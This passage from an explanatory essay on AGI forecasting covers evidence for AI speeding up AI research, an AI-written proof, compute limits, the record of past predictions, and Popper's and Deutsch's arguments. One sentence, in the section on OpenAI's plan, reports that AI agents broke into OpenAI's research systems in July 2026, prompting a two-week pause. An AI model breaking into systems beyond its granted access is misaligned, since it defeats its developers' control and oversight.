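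*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains where the public part of this estimate comes from. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR plotted its scores for released and unreleased models over time, dating each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it. After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The statistical interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

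METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought that other factors had mattered more a year earlier. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

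Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns more generally that the evidence is too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. METR's estimate is still the best available, because people outside the company made it and saw data that no other outsider had. It supports the claim that AI speeds up research considerably, but gives weaker support for the exact factor of two.

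METR's estimate led some forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system. In August, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. Their date is earlier than OpenAI's even though their standard is higher, since OpenAI's automated researcher would still have human supervisors.

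### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 finding no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and to investment in its organisation.

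Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. He may have used the term broadly enough to include AI-written code, or things may have changed within weeks. Until the company publishes new measurements, the October report deserves more weight because it compared progress with an earlier trend.

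DeepMind's result doesn't contradict METR's, which concerned another company. But it is a reason not to infer faster progress from the amount of code that AI writes, because a laboratory can automate most of its coding and still wait just as long for a good idea or a free cluster of chips.

### Whether AI can have a new idea

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can come up with research ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

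Khot's conjecture concerns a network of points, each of which must be given one of a fixed set of colours. Each link has a rule by which the colour of one point determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, a computer can find it easily by picking a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if a rule breaks. Khot conjectured that the task becomes intractable when even a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, according to the conjecture, no efficient method can distinguish a network in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which only 1% can, unless a class of famously hard problems turns out to be easy.

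The conjecture settles many other questions, including how to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is hopeless in the same sense.

Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Few people would be better placed to notice if the AI had merely combined known techniques. OpenAI also released a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify line by line, so the proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The proof refutes the claim that AI can only rearrange what people have already done, at least in the ordinary sense of "rearrange".

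A more careful sceptic could reply that the AI worked inside human concepts, since Khot had posed the question and two decades of research had built the theory around it. Perhaps a model trained on human writing can find new constructions but cannot form the kind of concept that starts a new field, as Einstein did when he explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. The proof does not rule this out. But the boundary between the two kinds of novelty is unclear, because many new concepts in mathematics began as constructions that somebody needed for a proof. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a direct test: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. However, there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train a strong model.

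It is also unclear how much AI research depends on new concepts. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in training efficiency to the accumulation of many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A system that finds small improvements quickly could therefore make substantial progress without being exceptionally original, but it would help less if AGI requires another breakthrough like the transformer.

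### From proofs to training runs

An AI system that looks for a proof can make thousands of bad attempts with little harm, because a checker rejects them. But it usually takes an experiment to tell whether a new way to train a model is better. The table compares three kinds of search. The last concerns an ability that several critics think AGI requires.

| | A proof | A training method that lowers the loss | A model that learns on the job for years |
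|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of success | The checker accepts every step | Lower loss for the same compute | It keeps improving as a person would |
| Time for one test | Usually minutes or hours | Hours for a small run, months for the largest | Months or years |
| How a quick test can mislead | Hardly, if the theorem is stated correctly | An idea may only pay off at large scale | Early progress may stop later |

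A week-long run on 1,000 graphics processors uses 168,000 processor-hours, which would cost $336,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Testing 1,000 ideas this way would cost $336 million. Researchers save money by trying ideas on small models first, but small experiments badly understated the value of the transformer.

Some AI research does resemble mathematics. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program and a computer scores the result. AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in training a network, and made one important part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster. That shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because the other parts took as long as before.

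How much the cost of experiments holds back research as a whole is the main point of dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

pace of discovery = √(labour × compute for experiments).

Cotra estimates that for AI to double the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, researchers must find better methods two to three times as fast as before. If the compute stays the same, doubling that pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. She raises the requirement to about ten times the labour because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff had said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. However, people voted with emoji, and METR gave the polls little weight.

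On this model, AI has to multiply researchers' work many times over to double the pace of research, and then do so again for the next doubling. A stricter view holds that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the speed-up at Anthropic rules this out, since labour grew much faster than before and compute did not. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow research later, particularly if many good ideas only work at scales nobody has tried yet. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

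Even with unlimited compute, a search needs a measure of success. A model's loss is one such measure, and it has fallen much faster at OpenAI since early 2026. Nobody has an equally quick measure of whether a model could hold a job for ten years. Automated research should therefore do best on the qualities that laboratories already measure, but the strongest doubts about present methods concern abilities that are slow or difficult to measure. A very good automated researcher might invent better measures, but nobody has seen one do this.

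### The plan by the five tests

OpenAI's goals can only be partly checked, because it has not published the success rate that an automated intern or researcher must reach. Having AI do research works for proofs and for carrying out other people's ideas, and METR's evidence suggests it already speeds up the improvement of existing methods. No AI system is publicly known to have found a new principle of learning by itself. The remaining work includes better planning and judgement, and OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

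The forecasts have been too cautious, which also counts as failure under NASA's rule. OpenAI met its first date by its own measure, and the speed-up at Anthropic surprised even specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The March 2028 target is a single date without a range or a budget, and safety problems could delay it. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had broken into its research systems, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Pachocki has since called on the whole industry to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI has good reason to expect much more capable research agents by 2028, but it is uncertain whether they will find what is still missing for AGI.

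## What the cases share and what studies of past predictions found

The table sets the eight cases against the five tests. Short entries hide some variation, especially where one row covers several projects.

| Case | Checkable goal | Principle shown to work | List of what remains | Forecasts that came true | Usable cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver, 1957 | Partly | On small puzzles | No | No | No |
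| Perceptron, 1958 | Partly | For one layer | Yes, but it underrated the hardest item | Modest ones only | No |
| Fifth Generation and Cyc, 1980s | Yes for hardware, partly for Cyc | Yes for hardware, no for learning by reading | Partly | Yes for hardware, no for Cyc | Nearly for hardware, no for Cyc |
| OpenAI's plans, 2015–16 | Yes for the 2016 goals | No, as the founders said | Partly | Few | No |
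| Scaling, from 2020 | Yes for loss, partly for AGI | Yes for loss, open for AGI | Yes for loss, no for AGI | Yes for loss, mixed for abilities | For the next model only |
| OpenAI's claim, 2025 | Partly | On gradable problems | No | About a year early | No |
| Four rival methods | Mainly Chollet's | On small tasks; Sutskever's is secret | Mainly Sutton's | Mostly no | No |
| AI that does the research | Partly | For proofs and for improving known methods | Partly | Progress beat them | No |

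None of the eight cases passes all five tests as a path to AGI, and nobody in any of them produced a usable estimate of AGI's cost. Scaling comes closest because it passes every test for the narrower aim of lowering a model's loss.

### What separated progress from stalling

Having a good plan made little difference to whether a programme succeeded. Lenat's team wrote the most detailed plan and Cyc still stalled, while OpenAI's founders admitted in 2016 that they lacked key ideas and their company went on to build ChatGPT. The five tests measure how well people could justify a claim when they made it, and people with a poorly justified claim can still succeed through luck or by learning quickly.

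Whether extra effort produced something useful mattered more. Cyc's stock of facts grew for decades without bringing it nearer to learning by reading. Heuristic search and scaling both require steeply increasing amounts of computation. A chess program that looked one move further ahead could still only play chess, but with scaling, small reductions in loss brought abilities that customers would pay for, and the revenue helped to finance the next step.

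The programmes that advanced also changed their methods more readily. OpenAI gave up on its household robot, stopped treating self-play as the main route and adopted Google's transformer, while Lenat kept to hand-entered knowledge for most of his career. This flexibility helps a laboratory but weakens any claim that it knew the path from the start.

Judgments of a method also change over time. In 1970 most researchers would have listed neural networks among the failures and symbolic AI among the successes. LeCun's or Sutton's method could recover as neural networks did. OpenAI's early plans are famous because the company succeeded, but other laboratories may have been just as flexible and failed. Eight cases chosen with hindsight can therefore suggest an explanation but cannot test it.

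### Ninety-five dated predictions

Several researchers have tried to do better by collecting predictions systematically. The best-known collection belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the risks of AI. Two of its researchers searched for predictions made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Experts made 62 of these predictions and non-experts made 33.

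The predicted dates varied widely, and the experts' dates were similar to the non-experts'. Among experts, 34% expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they wrote, compared with 39% of non-experts. A date about 20 years off is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that they may have retired by then. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

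Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect that experts would be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. Psychologists have found that expert judgement is good when people do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. People who forecast the arrival of AGI may never get that feedback.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time spans looked much like those of the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that the newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from the research group AI Impacts, shows why this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 a third of forecasters said AI was 10 years away, a third said 20 and a third said 30. By the end of 2010, three sets of 10-year predictions, two sets of 20-year predictions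 and one set of 30-year predictions have failed. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although these made up only a third of the total. So even if forecasters never change, failed predictions should have shorter time spans than the rest. If the time spans look the same, the older and newer predictions must have differed.

AI Impacts then compared the periods directly, using a cleaned version of the data. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar time spans. The six from before 1980 all had spans shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so the early forecasters were probably more optimistic.

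The conclusion that experts had no special skill at predicting when AGI would arrive still holds, but the 15 failed forecasts add little support for it. Until AGI exists, the only forecasts that can be scored are those whose dates have passed, and all of those are wrong. The median date in the original collection was 2030, which no longer seemed unreasonable by late 2026.

### How common early optimism was

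Muehlhauser found that only some AI researchers promised human-level machines within 20 years, mainly between 1956 and 1973, although people often say that researchers have always done so. One of them, I. J. Good, guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to design better machines by 1978, and in 1970 he moved a similar forecast to about 1994, give or take ten years. But most early AI papers did not discuss how fast the field would progress, and the MIRI search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about profitable expert systems. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other against promising too much.

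The first known poll, in 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group was right by most definitions of AGI, which had not been achieved by 2022. Few histories of AI mention these respondents, though almost all quote Simon and Minsky.

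Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases closely instead of counting predictions. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Its organisers, among them McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They were as expert as anyone at the time, had divided the problem sensibly, and knew that exhaustive search would not work. Armstrong and colleagues judged that few predictions so plausible have turned out so wrong. They judged Dreyfus, a bad-tempered outsider, to be largely right, so a reader in 1965 who relied on credentials would have trusted the wrong side.

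Armstrong and colleagues tested the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. They divided the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments of them, counting a prediction as true if it came true by 2011. The volunteers rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. This is a respectable score because many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. He had mostly extended the exponential trends in computing, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model deserved more trust than his judgement.

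### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who would never publish a forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and compared their answers with those from a similar 2016 survey. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

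| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can fully automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns describe nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the dates are between 69 and 104 years apart. Answers also depended on the form of the question. In 2023, people asked for the year by which the first event had an even chance of happening put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The answers vary so much with the wording that they are probably guesses made on the spot.

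Other surveys have produced similar dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, also gave 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

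Nobody can score these dates yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about narrower tasks. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked 32 of them in February 2023. He estimated that the survey's respondents had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

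Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or later, so their result is good for the overall pace. It is modest for telling tasks apart, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21.

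Researchers then became more cautious in their forecasts, just before progress sped up. Grace and colleagues could compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and the later surveys put 15 of the tasks further into the future. After ChatGPT came out, forecasts moved earlier. AI Impacts reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by more than half, which moved the expected date to around 2030.

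### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress as well as overestimated it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects several cases in which progress was faster than experts expected, and cites a series of forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned starting in 2021. The table lists errors of both kinds.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
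| Good, 1962: machines will design better machines by 1978 | They did not | Too optimistic |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Hospitals still needed more of them in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Researchers, 2016: progress in games and robotics by 2023 | Slower than they expected | Too optimistic |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: AI will solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022 | It solved 50% | Too pessimistic |
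| Researchers, 2022: AI will take years to write a good high-school history essay | It took months | Too pessimistic |
| Researchers, 2023: AI will probably need more than ten years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | OpenAI solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026 | Too pessimistic |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: by the end of the year, AI will reliably do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours | It reached 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too pessimistic |

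Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiology shows how someone can be right about a method but wrong about its consequences. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon do better. Neural networks did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and American hospitals employed more of them in 2025 than in 2016. In 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

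The optimistic errors in the table mostly concern whole jobs, robots or general intelligence. The pessimistic errors all date from after 2020 and concern text, code and mathematics, where a computer or a marking scheme can grade the answer. Amodei's forecast about code is an exception, because it was too optimistic by about a year at his own company. The pattern still gives reason to doubt that a run of beaten benchmarks means machines will soon do whole jobs, or that Simon's failed predictions mean machines will fail the next benchmark.

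### Two long-range forecasts that did well

In May 2020, just as GPT-3 came out, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that GPT-3's new abilities came from its size and that larger networks of the same kind would keep gaining more, because predicting text ever better eventually requires reasoning. Most laboratories did not yet share this view, but within three years they were all acting on it. The essay described a path to AGI but gave hardly any dates. Scaling kept producing progress for longer than most experts expected, though much of the progress he had expected from pretraining later came from reinforcement learning.

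Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, took the greater risk of describing the future year by year in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted in August 2021 and which covers 2022 to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted a craze for chatbots, training runs costing $100 million, American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, and models that work better when they reason in writing before they answer. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy at an expert level in 2025, but a system from Meta was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which had not happened to nearly that extent by 2026.

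Both men extrapolated the progress of a method that was already improving, as Kurzweil had done with computer chips. Their success supports the idea that people can predict such progress several years ahead. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2020 and 2021, and these two are famous because they turned out to be right. To separate skill from luck, someone would have to gather and score every comparably detailed forecast from those years.

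### Why the record is hard to read

The predictions are not all independent. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 in the cleaned MIRI collection came from three groups: five of the first AI scientists, 18 futurists who mostly knew one another in the 1990s, and 23 people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Because the futurists discussed their dates on the same mailing lists, their predictions should not be counted as 18 separate pieces of evidence.

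Many forecasts are also too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined past forecasts, in any field, that looked ten or more years ahead, and found little useful evidence in them. Forecasters often worded their claims imprecisely and rarely said how confident they were. Most forecasts also had no simple rival method to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult. Sarma and colleagues likewise list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

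Confident people are more likely to publish forecasts, and journalists are more likely to repeat theirs. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Among predictions made since 2000, it found a median date of 2033 for forecasters who appeared to be AGI researchers and 2051 for those who appeared to be other AI researchers. The boldest errors are the best known, which makes the whole field's record look worse than it was. Pessimists' errors, such as the claim that a computer would never write an essay, get less attention because few people go back to look for them.

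The studies also deal mainly with dates, while the dispute about a known path is about methods. Armstrong and Sotala put plans, which claim that a certain approach will succeed if people carry it out, in a separate category and left them for later work. Their 95 predictions therefore give little direct evidence about path claims. Rosenblatt chose the right family of methods with no idea of the timing, and in a study of dates he would count simply as a failure. Yet a predicted date often depends on an unstated claim about the path. Forecasters who expected AGI once computers matched the brain's processing power assumed that only hardware was missing, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that many never argued for this.

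### A base rate and how far it moves

One could ignore the details and ask how often such claims have come true. Four older path claims have had time to be tested: the General Problem Solver, the perceptron, the Fifth Generation (whose planners promised somewhat less than AGI) and Cyc. None led to AGI in the form its makers proposed. A rate of zero out of four would imply that success is impossible, so statisticians often use a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

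chance of success = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

This gives (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 17%, for the next claim. The trouble starts when someone else chooses the cases.

| Choice of cases | Successes | Chance for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| The four older claims | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| The same, with the three symbolic projects counted as one bet | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| The four plus 16 other methods that once raised high hopes (an assumed number) | 0 of 20 | 5% |
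| The four plus OpenAI's claim of 2025, if GPT-6 Astra is AGI and Rosenblatt gets credit for neural networks | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| Only methods that had already improved steadily over many orders of magnitude of compute | 0 of 0 | 50% |

The answer ranges from 5% to 50%, and sensible people defend each row. The last row has no earlier cases, so its 50% comes entirely from Laplace's two imaginary ones. Someone who thinks scaling resembles Cyc will choose one of the first three rows, and someone who thinks it is something new will choose the last. Most of their disagreement about whether scaling leads to AGI is about which row to use.

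If a laboratory says it has found the path to AGI but shows nothing else, the calculation still gives a reasonable starting probability, between 5% and 25%, that the claim is true. Once the laboratory shows a method that keeps improving, the evidence about that method should count for far more than four failures from the last century.

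## Whether discoveries can be predicted at all

The poor record of AGI forecasts might only mean that the forecasters were careless. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that forecasts which depend on future discoveries have a fault that no amount of care can remove. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced that he had refuted, "for strictly logical reasons", every theory that claims to know where history is going. His main target was Marxism. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the steps of his argument, which begins like this:

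1. What people come to know strongly affects what happens in history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The second step matters most. Popper argued that if we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already know it. Likewise, if the path to AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, nobody can describe the whole path. But McGrew thinks no such idea is missing, and Popper's argument can't disprove that.

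Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that the prediction cannot come true because he has just invented the wheel.

He could safely have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. He might even have had good reasons, for example if people were already rolling loads on logs. That prediction describes what the invention will do but not how it works, and "AGI" is the same kind of description.

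Sometimes a theory supports a more detailed prediction. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev noticed a gap below aluminium in his periodic table and predicted an element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, with an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9. Popper could correctly reply that Mendeleev's table already contained this knowledge. Lists of what AI lacks are less useful than Mendeleev's gap because nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. They can name a missing ability, such as "continual learning", but not the properties of the mechanism that would provide it.

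### Predicting progress without predicting ideas

Popper's argument also allows predictions of how a measured quantity will change. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested such predictions on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They compared six formulas for how the cost of a technology falls. Two of these matter most:

- Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.
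- Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. As a formula, cost = *a* ÷ (total production)^*w*. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

For each past year, the researchers fitted the formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two usually agree because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, as a version of Moore's law would predict.

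These forecasts are much less precise for later years. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Coal power cost about 5 cents, which is within both ranges, so even a good trend line could not show whether solar would be cheaper.

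Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. In the simplest version of their model, costs follow a steady trend with a random shock each year, and

typical error = *s* × √(*t* + *t*² ÷ *m*),

where *s* is the size of a typical shock, *t* is how many years ahead the forecast looks and *m* is how many years of data it uses. With ten years of data, a forecast for ten years ahead is about four times as uncertain as one for next year. Forecasters can therefore know roughly how far to trust a trend, which they can rarely do with a guess about a breakthrough.

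Progress can be regular even when every step takes an invention that nobody could have described beforehand. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year but can predict the number of fires fairly well, because many independent causes average out. Cheaper solar panels likewise came from many small improvements. Forecasters can use Wright's law to predict launch costs without knowing which rocket will lower them. *From Sputnik to Starship* uses it to forecast that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the amount launched keeps growing at its recent rate.

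Individual breakthroughs are harder to predict. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* concludes that *MIT Technology Review*'s forecasts of breakthrough technologies were poor, and suggests looking for rapid measured improvement instead. Trend forecasts can also be wrong. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies in which both experts and formulas mostly underestimated how fast costs would fall.

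The 62 technologies also needed at least ten years of cost and production data, so a technology that nobody had got to work, such as fusion power, could not qualify. The study is good evidence that people can forecast how a working technology will improve, but it doesn't show whether they can forecast when one will first work. Scaling laws have the same limit for abilities that no model has yet shown.

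### Deutsch's case for a theory first

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, applied Popper's ideas to AGI in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*. He argued that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. In a version published by the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that the field had nevertheless made "no progress whatever" in six decades.

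Deutsch's explanation was that programmers cannot specify people's ability to create new explanations the way they specify other programs. They can list in advance the right outputs of a program that converts temperatures, but to do the same for a program that makes discoveries, they would need to have made the discoveries themselves. He concluded that somebody must first work out how minds create explanations, which is a problem in philosophy. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* lists "progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points of a later talk by Deutsch.

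Natural selection produced human intelligence without a theory of intelligence or the goal of creating it. That intelligence is general, since people can learn biochemistry even though selection did not favour skill at it among their ancestors. A blind search can therefore find general intelligence. Training a neural network is also a search, and the people running it need not understand the result.

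But evolution took more than three billion years and an enormous number of organisms to produce intelligence, so it does not show that such a search will be quick. Our existence also does not show that evolution was likely to succeed, because intelligent beings would find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded, however rare such planets are.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 also count against Deutsch's claim, because AI systems produced new constructions that no programmer had specified, although nobody had solved his philosophical problem. Deutsch could reply that people chose the famous conjectures that AI proved. He holds that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. That reply protects his position, but it sets a higher standard than most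 definitions of AGI do, and most employees also work on problems that somebody else has chosen.

### Goals that mislead the search

AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman came to a similar conclusion from experiments. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal, so anyone who keeps only what looks like progress will throw them away. They accept that planning works for modest goals.

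Their best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008. A user saw 15 abstract images, each drawn by a small neural network, and picked the most appealing. The site then displayed randomly altered copies of the user's choice, and the user picked again. Anyone could publish an image or continue from somebody else's. After 74 generations, users had produced a convincing image of a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and nobody had chosen them for looking like a skull.

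Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to find six Picbreeder images again with the same software. This time a program selected the candidates, favouring those that looked most like the target. It made 20 attempts at each image, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 candidates.

| Target | Successful attempts, out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
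|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

Each failed attempt to produce the skull went through 4.5 million candidates, while the successful line on Picbreeder took about 1,100. A better measure of image similarity would not have helped, because the dish that led to the skull doesn't look like one.

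The comparison is less fair than it seems because the researchers picked the skull afterwards, for being striking, from the 9,758 images that users had published on Picbreeder. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person who sets out to evolve the skull again will almost certainly fail. The experiment shows that people without a shared goal often find something interesting. A laboratory that wants AGI is looking for a particular thing, and the experiment doesn't show that people working this way would find it.

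The failure also depended on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, report that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can reproduce the skull exactly. They fixed the network's layout in advance, which left less to discover. They still found a drawback to aiming at the target. In the network from Picbreeder, changing one connection could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth opens, whereas similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture. They suspect that large AI models have the same problem and that it hampers creativity and continual learning, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture.

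A second experiment did have a fixed goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the program rewarded robots for ending close to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending far from where earlier ones had ended. A robot's novelty score was the average distance from its end point to the nearest earlier ones. If the three nearest were 1, 2 and 9 units away, the score would be 4.

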